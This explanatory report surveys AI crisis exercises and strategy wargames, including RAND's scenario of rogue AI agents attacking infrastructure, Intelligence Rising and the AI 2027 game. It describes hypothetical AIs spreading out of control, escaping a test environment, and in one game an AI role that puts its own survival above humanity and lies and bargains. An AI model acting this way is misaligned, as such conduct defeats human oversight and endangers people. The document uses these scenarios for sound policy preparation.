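Smith and colleagues report on four runs of this scenario, held over two months starting in spring 2025. The scenario was set in the near future, in late 2025 or early 2026.

In the first turn, a cyberattack has hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the systems that control water and power supplies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruptions across the United States. A fictional intelligence assessment reports similar attacks around the world, and nobody knows who is responsible.

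Every group discussed who the likeliest attacker was and whether China was involved, because the answer determined much of what they would recommend.

| Suspected attacker | Response the players had in mind | Role of China |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
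| Rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Partner whose help is needed at once |

The United States can hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait and, in the same week, ask it to help lock down the world's networks. A president who wrongly blames China loses a partner the country urgently needs, but wrongly trusting China may mean sharing details of American defences with the attacker.

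That is a strong reason to wait for better evidence. But the players also wanted to know whether more attacks were coming, and said that not knowing would push them towards aggressive and preventive measures, even disruptive ones.

Players who don't know who the attacker is can partly get around the problem by choosing actions that make sense in any case. The no-regret actions they listed included strengthening cyberdefences for critical infrastructure, better protecting military command and communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

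These measures are no-regret only in the sense that they are worth taking whoever the attacker is. Isolating a data centre also cuts off the hospitals or banks that rely on it. A president might well regret some of the measures if the attack turned out to be smaller than it looked. The players said they did not know how their emergency measures would affect the economy and society, and asked for analysis of this.

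In the second turn, set a week later in the story, the players learn that autonomous AI agents carried out the attack. The agents have spread through networks worldwide and begun taking over factories. Nobody controls them, their motives are unknown, and they do not communicate.

All four groups wanted to counterattack but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which participants in Ottawa had also considered. They recommended large-scale coordination with companies, civil society and other countries. In one run, players pointed out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the telecommunications network needed for that coordination.

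Two groups discussed what to ask of the public, and neither reached agreement. Some players wanted a form of civil defence, in which citizens might even destroy potentially dangerous machines. Others warned that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. In every run, some players argued that only AI could defend against AI-enabled attacks, so they wanted a plan to keep AI research and development going during the emergency. That plan could easily conflict with an order to shut down data centres.

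The second turn is useful because players have to revisit the advice they gave in the first. Any group that recommended mobilising against China now has to ask for Chinese help, and the facilitator closes with questions that make the group consider the harm its earlier advice would have done. Unlike a real president, however, the players know they are in an exercise about advanced AI, so they have reason to suspect an AI agent from the start.

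### From notes to three lists

For each discussion, RAND's analysts list the key issues on which the players' advice depended, the capabilities the players found missing, and the playbooks they wanted.

Dedicated notetakers listen for all three during the session. They record what players ask for outright and also needs that the discussion only implies. Analysts who watched the exercise then go through the notes and compare them across runs of the same scenario. For the Robot Insurgency runs they arrived at seven key issues, seven capabilities and five playbooks. Smith and colleagues list these separately, but some of them line up:

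| Key issue | Capability | Playbook |
|---|---|---|
| Who did this? | Rapid analysis of AI models, including who built or owns an agent and whether the attack was deliberate | Diplomatic channels for fast international cooperation |
| Which machines can the government shut down without shutting down everything? | Targeted shutdowns, in coordination with the companies that make and run the machines | A shutdown plan that avoids catastrophic harm to residents |
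| What does the rogue agent want, and can anyone communicate with it? | Means to counterattack | Rules of engagement for novel threats |

A government can use the lists to prepare for a crisis. For example, if officials do not know which water systems they could safely disconnect, someone can find out beforehand. However, an exercise is almost bound to end with a request for more capabilities and playbooks, because the researchers set out to ask which ones the players wanted. Analysts also have to interpret the discussion to produce the lists. If a player says, "I need to know whether they'll hit us again," one analyst may reasonably record a need for faster analysis of vulnerabilities, while another might record a need for better spies.

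The lists also don't include costs. Players in all four runs wanted backups for critical infrastructure, such as finance, food supply and health care, but they didn't have to say what the government should give up to pay for them. The science minister could not tell from the lists whether her testing body should get the money ahead of the backups.

### What brevity buys and what it costs

RAND kept the format short so that it could repeat the exercise with many different groups. Nobody knows which effects of AGI will matter most, so the researchers wanted ideas from people with varied experience. A minister who would refuse a full day may agree to two hours, particularly if there is nothing to read beforehand. The four Robot Insurgency runs had 50 participant places and eight hours of play in total.

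An exercise this short can't go into much depth. If the briefings take half an hour, twelve players share the remaining 90 minutes, and each can speak for seven and a half minutes across both turns. That is enough time to establish that the government needs a shutdown plan, but far too little to write one or to discover that two agencies both believe they have the authority to carry it out.

Players also cannot learn whether their decisions would have worked, because RAND writes the scenario in advance. Even if a group responds brilliantly in the first turn, the agents still spread in the second. The fixed scenario provides the comparability that Millot and colleagues wanted, but it means that when players call a capability important, they are giving an informed opinion about a measure that nobody has tried, even inside the game.

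Longer exercises can cover more. In June 2024 the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, a US government partnership with industry, brought together more than 50 experts from governments and companies for a four-hour exercise on an AI security incident. An official told Axios that it explored how government and industry could share information with each other (*Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*, 2024). Firms including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia took part, so the exercise involved some of the people who would have to share that information.

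RAND has a slower method for the narrower question of which way of organising a military headquarters works best when things go wrong. *A Wargame Method for Assessing Risk and Resilience of Military Command-and-Control Organizations* describes a preparation session followed by a one- or two-day event in which 12 to 24 participants assess the alternatives against set measures. This takes far more of their time, but it produces a comparison of specific options rather than a list of wishes.

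The largest exercises involve whole organisations. In Cyber Europe 2026, more than 5,000 people from public agencies and industry spent two days responding to simulated attacks on ports and railways (Digital Watch, *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*, 2026). An exercise on that scale can test whether essential services would keep running. A sensible government would use a two-hour session to find out which plan it lacks, have staff write it, and then test it in a longer exercise with the people who would carry it out.

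### The German, Dutch and French exercises

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute (a government body) and Mila (an AI research institute in Quebec) have jointly used the same method with European governments. They ran one exercise each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, based on the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members during a crisis in two turns. Shamir and colleagues published the findings in July 2026.

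The crisis involves FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model whose developer the government publicly backs and funds. Criminals are using the model for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials knew from the start what tool the attackers were using, so their problem differed from that of the players in Robot Insurgency. They had to decide whether they were facing a national crisis or an unusually bad stretch of ordinary crime. In the American scenario, 26 deaths have already made it clear that there is a crisis when the exercise begins. Both groups found important gaps, but which gaps they found depended largely on how their scenario opened.

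In the first turn, the ministers have some leverage because there is a company they can pressure. They can ask it to restrict access to FlowGPT, and they can attach conditions to its public funding. Either step is painful because it means admitting that they backed a dangerous product and weakening a firm they regard as a strategic asset.

In the second turn, a competing model appears that is just as capable and has few safety constraints. It is open-weight, so people can download it and run it on their own machines, and no one can recall the copies. Criminals who lose access to FlowGPT can switch to the new model, so ministers no longer have the leverage they had in the first turn. Ministers who have already cracked down on FlowGPT have hurt their own national champion and may have gained very little.

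From the discussions, Shamir and colleagues drew six priorities for preparation:

- Escalation thresholds agreed in advance. Without them, participants spent time debating what they were facing when they should have been responding to it.
- Systematic reviews of cyberdefences. National agencies had no baseline for how exposed infrastructure and government systems were, so they could not decide what to protect first.
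- Independent technical capacity to evaluate AI risks, so that governments need not rely on the developer's account.
- Targeted crisis communications. Participants found specific, practical information for the people most exposed more useful than broad warnings or silence.
- International frameworks that governments can activate quickly, since negotiations during the crisis were too slow.
- Structured information flows between developers and government. Public funding and government purchasing can give the state leverage to obtain more information.

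A threshold can be simple. In an invented example, a government agrees that ministers will meet within four hours if attacks that use the same AI model interrupt emergency care at three hospitals in two days. The number three is somewhat arbitrary, but officials can argue about it calmly in advance. The rule might still miss an unexpected kind of attack, so someone also needs the authority to call the meeting even if the threshold hasn't been met.

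The second turn works as a rough test of the six priorities. Thresholds, cyberdefence reviews and crisis communications are just as useful against an open-weight model. Information flows become less valuable, because funding conditions don't bind a developer the government does not fund, and even a cooperative developer cannot see what people do with copies on their own machines. Part of the independent testers' work might become easier, because they could download the model and examine it without asking for permission. They could tell the science minister what criminals can do with the model, but they could not remove the criminals' access to it.

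International cooperation also matters more in the second turn, and the officials disagreed about how far to extend it. The options included sharing threat intelligence only within small groups of trusted allies and sharing it widely, including with potential adversaries. The American players faced a similar choice over China and wanted a private channel to Beijing set up before a crisis.

The European officials also discussed using the attention, money and political will that a crisis brings to make lasting preparations. This fits RAND's expectation that policy will develop through shocks. The published summary combines the results from the three countries and mentions no survey of participants, so readers cannot tell whether French officials would have declared a crisis earlier than German ones, or how many participants changed their views.

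### Making use of many runs

RAND's programme has grown quickly. Rich Girven, a RAND researcher, reported in autumn 2025 that the team had run 52 exercises over the previous year, using nine scenarios, for more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a session, that is about 13 players per session. By August 2026, RAND was citing "hundreds" of simulations. If that means at least 200 sessions of the same kind, the team ran about 150 more in ten months, around three times as many as in the previous year.

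Repeating the exercise brings in more people and ideas, but doesn't by itself show which of the requested capabilities would help. Smith and colleagues propose changing the conditions in future runs, for example by letting players trace the attack quickly or by making infrastructure better protected, to see whether players' choices change. Bartels calls this a game about alternative conditions. Smith and colleagues also suggest giving players a finished playbook to criticise, which would make the session more like an evaluation game.

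Such comparisons need many runs, which is the best argument for keeping each run short. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all groups would recommend mobilising against China when they cannot trace the attack, and only a fifth would do so when they can. Even with a difference this large, four runs of each version would leave a 28% chance that the groups able to trace the attack recommend mobilisation at least as often as the others, in which case the researchers would see no benefit. With 25 runs of each version, that chance falls below 2%. The organisers would also have to assign players to the two versions at random, so that the more hawkish officials did not all end up in one.

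The science minister could request the same comparison for her testing body, with half the groups in the FlowGPT crisis receiving an independent risk assessment as well as the developer's. If both halves gave the same advice, she would have reason to doubt that the testers would make much difference in such a crisis. If the advice differed, she would know that the information influences people in her position, but not whether it improves their decisions.

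## How does a strategy game with rival teams work?

In a strategy game, what happens next depends largely on the other teams, whereas the organisers of a crisis exercise like RAND's write the second turn in advance.

Suppose the science minister plays a strategy game and uses her first turn to set up her testing body. The team playing an AI company may show the testers an older model and keep its best one hidden. The team playing a rival state may decide that the testers' computers are the easiest place to steal a model from. In the next turn, the minister has to deal with both problems, neither of which was in any briefing paper.

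Teams can therefore race, deceive each other and make treaties without anyone having scripted these events. But the organisers write the rules, which can push players towards a race almost as strongly as a script would.

### The rules of Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is the best-documented game of this kind about AI. Shahar Avin, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), conceived it after taking part in a three-person role-play in Oxford in 2017, which, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, "did not end well". It was a free-form exercise for two years, until Avin and his collaborators gave it structured rules in 2019. They moved it online in 2020. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) describes the rules of both versions and what happened when people played the online one.

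Four teams play, usually with two or three people each. One team plays the United States, one plays China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years and takes about half an hour. A game has four to six turns, according to *A Strategic Exploration of AI Futures*, a briefing for players.

Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, from a new law to a naval blockade. Two actions are not enough to attend to everything, so a government that wants to regulate AI, defend its networks and win the next election has to neglect one of these goals.

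The team also assigns its AI researchers to projects on a technology tree, a chart showing which discoveries unlock which others. The online version has two branches, one for language and models of the world and one for systems that learn by trial and error in increasingly complex environments. Discoveries bring immediate rewards. According to the players' briefing, a general language model adds a point of talent, and automated propaganda adds a point of soft power. Some discoveries also create "concerns", harmful side effects that players can try to reduce.

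The fourth and highest level is what Gruetzemacher and colleagues call radically transformative AI, which changes society as deeply as farming or the steam engine did. It can be AGI, which in the game is a single system pursuing goals, or a wide range of separate AI services.

The facilitator tracks each team's military ("hard") power, influence ("soft" power), cyber power and budget, as well as global stability. A team wins if one of its four resources stays three points above the next highest for a full turn, or if it safely develops transformative AI. Everyone loses if global stability falls to zero, or if anyone develops transformative AI without sufficient safety measures.

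All teams commit to their moves before they learn what the others have chosen, and the facilitator then resolves the moves together. Teams may keep research and some policy actions secret, and the facilitator resolves those privately. The players' briefing requires at least one of the two policy actions to be public. Players can try anything, so the facilitator judges how hard each action would be and then rolls six-sided dice. A five or a six counts as a success.

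### One turn, step by step

Here is an invented turn from the middle of a game.

| Team | Public action | Secret action | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Offers more visas to AI researchers | Helps Alphabet defend its networks | Safety |
| China | Proposes a treaty on joint safety research | Tries to steal Alphabet's research | Safety |
| Alphabet | Promises to put safety first | Poaches researchers from Tencent | The next level of language AI |
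| Tencent | Recruits programmers through its video games | Lends China its cyber power | The next level of trial-and-error learning |

The facilitator starts with the theft. Because Tencent is helping, she gives China three dice and requires one success. Each die fails two times in three, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. It would also have been reasonable to remove one die because of American help for Alphabet. That would have lowered the chance to 56%, a difference that could decide the game.

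The theft succeeds, and she tells only China and Tencent. She then announces that the visas have attracted researchers and that China has offered a treaty. The American players discuss the offer believing they are well ahead, and turn it down because they see no reason to share. They might have accepted if they had known the lead was gone. If they discover the theft next turn, they will probably conclude that the treaty was a trick, although the Chinese players may have meant it sincerely.

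No one scripted the Americans' mistake or the distrust that may follow. A minister who has made such a mistake in the game may ask different questions about the next real treaty, such as what her own side would need to know before signing.

### What the facilitators saw in 43 games

Between September 2020 and July 2024, three facilitators who had all helped create the game ran it 43 times, totalling almost 200 hours of play. After each game, the organisers encouraged the facilitator to fill in a form describing the main events and ranking eleven themes, such as espionage and military threats, by prominence, but forms exist for only 17 games.

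To collect lessons from the games, a researcher who had not facilitated any of them gave each of the three facilitators a summary of his own forms as a reminder. Each facilitator then separately answered three questions: what policymakers need to know about AI over the next ten years, which patterns kept recurring, and how his own views had changed. In a joint session, the three grouped their answers into clusters and named them. They found twelve clusters of recurring patterns. These patterns are based on the facilitators' recollections, and most are described with words like "often" and "usually" rather than counts.

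Races were the most common theme. When all research was public, the companies almost always raced each other. In most games, governments joined the race by backing companies with money, contracts or partnerships. In a large minority, states competed directly, which often required nationalising firms first. Companies spent much time persuading governments that safety mattered, but tended to neglect it themselves until the last turns.

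When a team was about to deploy transformative AI, the facilitator almost always asked whether it wanted to wait. No team in the 43 games delayed deployment because of an imminent safety concern, even though many players already knew about the risks. In some games, players paused development earlier, and those games often ended better. If real companies behave like the players, a government that wants a pause should seek it well before any developer is close to deploying transformative AI.

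Theft of models or research secrets was among the most common events in all the games. Late in a game, one bloc often led in research while another led in cyber power, so the second could steal the first's work. Some teams played well for hours, then lost everything because they had not secured their systems. Gruetzemacher and colleagues observed that a build-up of cyber power could be more destabilising than a military build-up, possibly because teams could do it in secret.

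Government teams mostly reacted to problems that had already appeared. While companies worked on automating jobs on a large scale or on transformative AI, some government players were still busy with misinformation and data protection. In an example from Gruetzemacher and colleagues, global stability starts at 7 out of 10 and drops to 2 or 3 by the fourth turn.

Agreements to slow down or to develop AI jointly were rare. Where one existed, the facilitator could secretly ask each party whether it was complying, and usually at least one team with a lot of research capacity was not. In quite a few games, the trailing bloc attacked the leader to stop it from reaching transformative AI. Fighting over Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, slowed AI development without stopping it. Nuclear weapons were used in a few games.

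The best endings came when teams recognized the problem early, spent years building trust and agreed to treaties with strict verification. Even then, the facilitator typically had to roll dice to determine whether the AI was safe.

### Which patterns came from the players?

Most of these patterns reflect both the players' choices and the designers' choices, so a reader has to separate the two before drawing lessons from them.

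| Pattern | What the rules or the facilitator supplied | What the players supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Policy comes too late | Companies race ahead and cause new problems unless governments act early | Governments spent their actions on other things |
| China and its companies act as one | American nationalisation has to pass extra checks, for opposition in Congress or the courts | Chinese teams sat together and planned jointly without being told to |
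| Agreements break down | The facilitator offers each party a secret chance to cheat | At least one party usually took it |
| Nobody delays deployment | Safe transformative AI wins the game | Teams declined an explicit offer to wait |

The last row is the most informative because the players had a clear alternative and, under the rules, everyone could lose if the system was unsafe. The first row is weaker evidence. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would move faster than passive governments, which they believe happens in reality. The games therefore show that players rarely overcame this handicap, but not that real governments have it.

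Some results also reflect the players more than the people they portrayed. Teams playing China tended to take safety at least as seriously as those playing the United States, and more seriously than those playing companies. But most players were American or European, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues doubt that confident role-play is necessarily accurate. The result is therefore evidence of how Westerners with an interest in AI imagine Chinese leaders, and it would be a mistake for an official to rely on it to predict Beijing's behaviour.

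Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge the other main weakness, that the same people designed the game, ran it and wrote the paper. They regularly exchanged experiences while running the games, so their three memories of the same pattern are not independent observations. Forms exist for 40% of the 43 games, so even a pattern that appeared in every form could have been absent from more than half of the games. The facilitators also became considerably more worried about a military conflict over AI as they ran the games, which may have influenced how they narrated later ones.

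In 2019 the designers made AI progress faster than they expected, to show players that it might surprise them. They later found this pace closer to reality than their own expectations. But they gave the leading roles to very large firms and treated start-ups as outside shocks, so they largely missed the rise of companies like OpenAI.

### Later versions and two other games

In 2023 the designers added a "policy tree", which brings newer research on governing the most advanced AI into the game. Gruetzemacher and colleagues excluded games with this feature from their analysis. The policy tree could matter a good deal, because they had found that government teams struggled to invent effective regulation. The 43 games do not show whether government teams would act sooner if they had better policies available.

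Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) reported that by March 2025, players could represent companies such as OpenAI or DeepSeek. A full game took four to five hours, and a shortened version took about three. Ross Gruetzemacher told Axios that attempts to shorten it further had failed. Technology Strategy Roleplay (TSR), the charity that now manages the game, has also moved into other exercises. TSR's job notice *Senior Events Associate* mentions one called Science 2030, which the charity is delivering with Google DeepMind.

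The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, runs a game based on its scenario *AI 2027*, in which self-improving AI becomes superhuman by the end of 2027. It has run the game more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each game takes four hours and works for eight to 14 people. Past participants include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists.

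The AI Futures Project's game begins in April 2027 of the scenario. An American company has just built an AI that is better at programming than any human, and China has stolen it and is running its own copy. The project examines what players do next, whereas players of Intelligence Rising can spend several turns reaching such a situation.

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Steven Adler, whom the project thanks for reviewing drafts of *AI 2027*, describes a run he took part in. About a dozen people each played a single role, such as the US president, the president's chief of staff or the whole community of AI safety researchers. Each round lasted 30 minutes and represented a few months. The pace of AI progress followed the scenario, so players could not slow it simply by doubting the forecast.

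Adler played the AI. At the start, he rolled dice to determine its values, and got an AI that would put its own survival ahead of humanity's good. The biggest difference from Intelligence Rising is that a person plays the AI and can lie, bargain and wait. In Intelligence Rising, the teams build the AI, and a dice roll near the end can decide whether it is safe. As Adler points out, a person is still much less capable than a superintelligence, so the other players probably face an easier opponent than they would in reality.

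According to the AI Futures Project, most runs end with someone developing superintelligence, which follows human intentions in some runs but not in others. Governments sometimes fail to notice what is happening and leave power to the leading company. Every run includes cyberattacks, some include an invasion of Taiwan, and a few escalate to a third world war. The project gives no counts beyond this and has published little about its rules. In its call for developers, *Help the AI 2027 team make an online AGI wargame*, the project hopes that millions of people will eventually play an online version, with language models in the other roles. One volunteer who answered the call asked where to find the rules, because the published summary contained hardly any.

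RAND's game Tsunami is about relations between states. Players make the choices national leaders face in developing AGI and introducing it into societies that also have economic, military and cultural troubles, as *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) explains. The game covers the period after AGI arrives, which Intelligence Rising mostly leaves out because its games typically stop once transformative AI arrives. A government that expects to live with AGI built elsewhere might learn more from that period than from the race to build it.

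### Do these games assume the race they find?

Critics can object that a game that gives rival teams a goal and a prize for reaching it will produce a race whatever the real world is like. Intelligence Rising rewards a team that gets far enough ahead, and the AI Futures Project's game begins with a theft and a narrow lead. Leaders who play may come to believe that a race is inevitable and then help to start one.

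An invented example shows how much the scoring affects each team's choices. Two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 3 points. If both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each state scores higher by racing, whatever the other does.

Now suppose that each state that races also endangers everybody, which lowers both sides' expected scores by *L* points. The designer's choice of *L* then largely determines how the game ends. If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 − *L* from racing and 3 from holding back. If its rival races, it gets 1 − 2*L* from racing and −*L* from holding back. Racing is therefore always better when *L* is below 1, and holding back is always better when *L* is above 2. When *L* is between 1 and 2, each state wants to race only if the other does not.

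Formal work on AI races has similar findings. A game-theory report from RAND suggests that incentives will favour faster development until coordination mechanisms are in place, based on a shared understanding of the global risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) extends a model of the race to include risks that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control, and finds that these could create conditions for cooperation.

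Intelligence Rising's designers reasonably reply that the enormous money and power at stake tempt companies and states to race, so a game without that temptation would be less realistic. They also tried adding other actors in early versions and found that those with neither advanced AI research nor the authority to govern it rarely changed the outcome. The rules also include a version of *L*, since everyone loses if unsafe AI appears, but players still raced.

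Players in a strategy game risk only some pride if they lose. They also know when the game is nearly over, so a team that breaks a treaty in the final turn need not worry about its reputation afterwards. Real governments have to deal with each other the following year. The format may therefore explain some of the late betrayals in the 43 games.

The designers also want players to learn that cooperation is necessary. Gruetzemacher told Axios that he wants the Trump administration to play so that it sees the need for some coordination on developing AI. CSER lists making transformative AI and its risks "feel more plausible" among the game's purposes. These aims are legitimate for a teaching game, but if players come to share the designers' existing beliefs, that shouldn't count as a new finding.

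The AI Futures Project defends starting in April 2027 by saying that this is the last moment in its scenario that feels anywhere close to a robust prediction, because it expects no major government intervention before then. Someone who expects slower progress will reject that premise, and the project offers $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario. *AGI animals wargame* describes how another group adapted the exercise to a different question, in a three-hour version with roles that included governments, AI companies, meat producers and animal advocates.

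The objection is serious for anyone who uses the games to estimate how likely a race is, but much less so for a minister who wants to know what she might do in one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues would like other groups to build their own games so that people can compare the lessons. An organiser could go further and change the rules between runs, for example by starting half of them with a verified treaty in force. If players raced in both versions, the result would be harder to attribute to the starting position. The facilitator would still have to decide how easily a team could cheat on the treaty, and that judgement might determine whether the treaty held.

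## Who takes part, who pays, and what changes when companies and civil society join?

RAND names policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners as the audience for its AGI exercises. The people who played the Robot Insurgency scenario, about a cyberattack by rogue AI agents, were a narrower group. Smith and colleagues give their backgrounds:

| Players | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
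|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former US government principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former US government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All players | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Two-thirds of the players were analysts from RAND, other think tanks, or universities. In the third run, eleven of the twelve players were analysts, nine of them junior. Only the fourth run consisted entirely of current or former officials.

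The text beside the table suggests that every group included a former principal (the most senior category), but the table shows none in the third group. The table also counts current and former officials together, so readers can't tell how many of the seven principals still held office.

How much participants' seniority matters depends on the purpose of the exercise. A junior analyst who studies AI may be as good as a former deputy secretary at noticing that the government has no shutdown plan. But the analyst's decisions in the exercise are poor evidence of what a cabinet would do under pressure, and the analyst has no authority to fix the missing plan afterward.

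The table has no row for companies or civil society. In all four runs, players wanted manufacturers to help shut down machines, but RAND had invited nobody to speak for those companies. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, by Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026), covers ten exercises on another RAND scenario. The guest list looks similar, with 119 senior officials, analysts and subject experts taking part.

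Intelligence Rising, the strategy game about an AI race, has had few government clients, if any. Of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analysed, five took place at conferences, all of them events of the effective altruism movement, whose members look for the most effective ways to do good and often see AI as a grave danger. An appendix sorts the other 38 by type of client but has no government category. Three games are listed as "other", and even if governments commissioned all three, that would be only 8% of the 38. Officials may have played in games that others arranged. Twenty-one of the 38 games were paid engagements, and 17 were unpaid.

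Players like these tell us little about how a cabinet would behave. However, the finding that no team delayed deployment may be stronger because these players already worried about AI, and less worried people would probably not delay either.

### How organisers find participants

RAND's team first looked for current and former officials whose offices dealt with AI policy. It then added agencies with security responsibilities that AGI might affect, and invited people from the Pentagon, the Departments of State, the Treasury and Commerce, and the intelligence agencies. Invitees and RAND's own AI specialists suggested further names. The team also invited policymakers who had taken an interest in AI, even if their latest job did not involve it. For each exercise, it chose a date when it was confident that at least ten people with varied backgrounds would attend. Intelligence Rising recruited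 by word of mouth.

These are sensible ways to recruit participants, but they favour people who already care about the subject. Suppose that 20% of senior officials are seriously worried about advanced AI, and that half of them accept an invitation, compared with a tenth of their colleagues. If 100 officials are invited, ten worried ones and eight others attend, so the worried share rises from 20% to 56%. The organisers could then truthfully report that most participants see AI as urgent, but the figure would mainly reflect who accepted.

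RAND wanted a mix of technical experts and interested non-experts because a similar mix might make policy in a real crisis. But a real cabinet meeting would also include people with no interest in AI, such as a treasury secretary who thinks the topic is hype, and recruiting people by interest is unlikely to reach them. An organiser who wants such people has to ask a minister's office to choose participants by the job they hold.

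### Deputies and the Chatham House Rule

A minister has good reasons to send a deputy. The session usually requires no decision from her, her diary fills up weeks ahead, and she may look ill-informed in front of people she will have to negotiate with later. The deputy often knows the subject better as well. But a deputy can rarely promise money or commit the ministry, and the minister only reads in a two-page note that nobody knew whom to call, without having experienced that herself.

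Confidentiality makes senior people more willing to come. The Chatham House Rule protects the speaker's name and affiliation, as well as the identity of everyone else who attended. An official can admit that her agency has no plan, or a company's head of safety can admit that the last round of tests was rushed, without being named in the press.

The rule is awkward for a deputy who has to report back to a minister. If a participant from an AI company says the company would need three days to tell the government about a dangerous fault, the deputy can pass this on but can't name the company, which is probably what the minister most wants to know.

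The rule also hides a good deal from readers. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, held a closed session under the rule in London in December 2025. It transcribed the discussion, removed the names and analysed the text using a software platform. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* presents its recommendations as ideas that "gathered notable support" and does not claim consensus. Readers cannot tell how many people supported an idea, or whether the companies in the room supported or opposed it.

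### Sessions for mixed audiences

Companies took part in such exercises as early as 1995, when Molander and colleagues at RAND invited telecommunications and information systems firms to join senior security officials in rehearsing attacks on computer networks. More recent sessions also include civil society, and in some, the players no longer advise a president.

In RAND's Business and Civil Society scenario, players take on the roles of business and civil society leaders, according to Society Speaks' *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Business and Civil Society Scenario* (2026), a summary on a public discussion site. Players may not act as real leaders would. For example, a former official playing a union leader may demand retraining schemes because officials think in terms of schemes, while an actual union leader might threaten a strike.

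RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* covers 26 games held between April 2025 and May 2026, some of this scenario and others about an economic crisis. The players came from the United States, Europe and Asia. They included people who had worked in government, leaders of companies and civil society groups, AI policy researchers and think tank staff.

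The London session was part of the Athens Roundtable, a conference that is not always held in Athens. The session brought together 36 experts from 12 countries, including people from leading AI companies, national AI safety institutes, the OECD and UNESCO.

The largest of these gatherings was the forum that Congressmen Foster and Lieu took part in. The Federation of American Scientists and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter limits on advanced AI, held it in the US Capitol on 18 September 2025 and published the report in January 2026. About 80 people attended from government, national security institutions, universities, industry and civil society. They discussed the issues in panels rather than playing through a crisis.

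For comparison, the only participants in the German, Dutch and French exercises run by Shamir and colleagues were senior government officials. The mixed groups raised several matters that do not appear among the six priorities from those exercises:

| Session | Additional matters |
|---|---|
| RAND's 26 games | Mass job losses, shrinking tax revenue, AI companies with power to rival governments |
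| The Future Society, London | Legal liability, whistleblowers, companies' reasons for hiding incidents, response plans that nobody has tested |
| Federation of American Scientists, Washington | Warning signs based on what AI can do, a central government office for AI risk, China's different approach to AI |

In nearly every RAND game, players warned that AGI could displace whole categories of workers faster than retraining or unemployment systems could respond. Governments that rely on income tax would then lose revenue just as demand for public spending rose. Players also feared that a few AI companies could resist oversight and capture political processes. Among other measures, RAND recommends emergency fiscal measures that legislators approve in advance and that take effect once job losses cross a set threshold. This threshold resembles the escalation thresholds in the European exercises,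 but the trigger is unemployment instead of a cyberattack. Exercises could use it to rehearse at least part of the gradual displacement of people by AI, which is otherwise hard to fit into a crisis exercise.

The European officials had asked for better information from developers, and the London session explored further why it is so hard to get. A developer knows how its model behaves, while the business that builds a product on it sees what happens to customers. Confidentiality clauses in their contract typically prevent them from sharing this knowledge. When somebody is harmed, each can plausibly blame the other, and the victim may not know whom to sue. Companies also have reason to keep incidents quiet because disclosure brings lawsuits, regulators and bad press.

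Participants in London found no easy way to change this. Punishing companies that disclose an incident discourages disclosure, while making disclosure voluntary makes it easier for them to hide serious harm. If disclosure is mandatory, companies may file reports that meet the legal requirements but contain nothing useful. The Future Society recommends mandatory reports for severe incidents and voluntary channels for near misses. It also wants developers to document how they use their most powerful models internally before release, since dangerous behaviour may first appear during that use.

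At the Capitol, participants warned against treating competition with China as a simple race to AGI. They said American firms often emphasise breakthroughs, while China puts more weight on spreading AI through existing industries. A minister who has just played Intelligence Rising would benefit from hearing this, because China's goals in the game are much the same as everyone else's.

The comparison can't show that companies and civil society introduced these subjects, because the scenarios differed. The European officials were dealing with criminals using an AI model for cyberattacks, so they had little reason to bring up income tax. RAND's players faced an economic crisis in some of the games, so job losses were bound to come up. The summary of the 26 games also merges everyone's views, so a reader can't separate what union leaders said from what former officials said. To learn what a mixed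 group adds, an organiser would have to run the same scenario several times with officials alone and several times with a mixed group.

The agreement between the groups is more useful to the science minister. The reports from the European officials, RAND's players and the Washington participants all recommend independent government capacity to evaluate advanced AI. These findings are not fully independent, since RAND staff worked on the first two and RAND experts attended the Washington forum. Still, the recommendation was the same across different countries, scenarios and participants.

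### What companies rehearse in private

AI companies also hold their own exercises. Axios reported in October 2026 that executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies were privately working through what would happen after an AI catastrophe. They think the most likely event is a cyberattack that cuts off financial services, the internet, electricity or water. NDTV's *AI Companies Prepare For Public Backlash After Potential Catastrophic Incident* describes possible causes, including a swarm of AI agents that escapes from a test environment and an attacker who finds a new way to misuse existing models.

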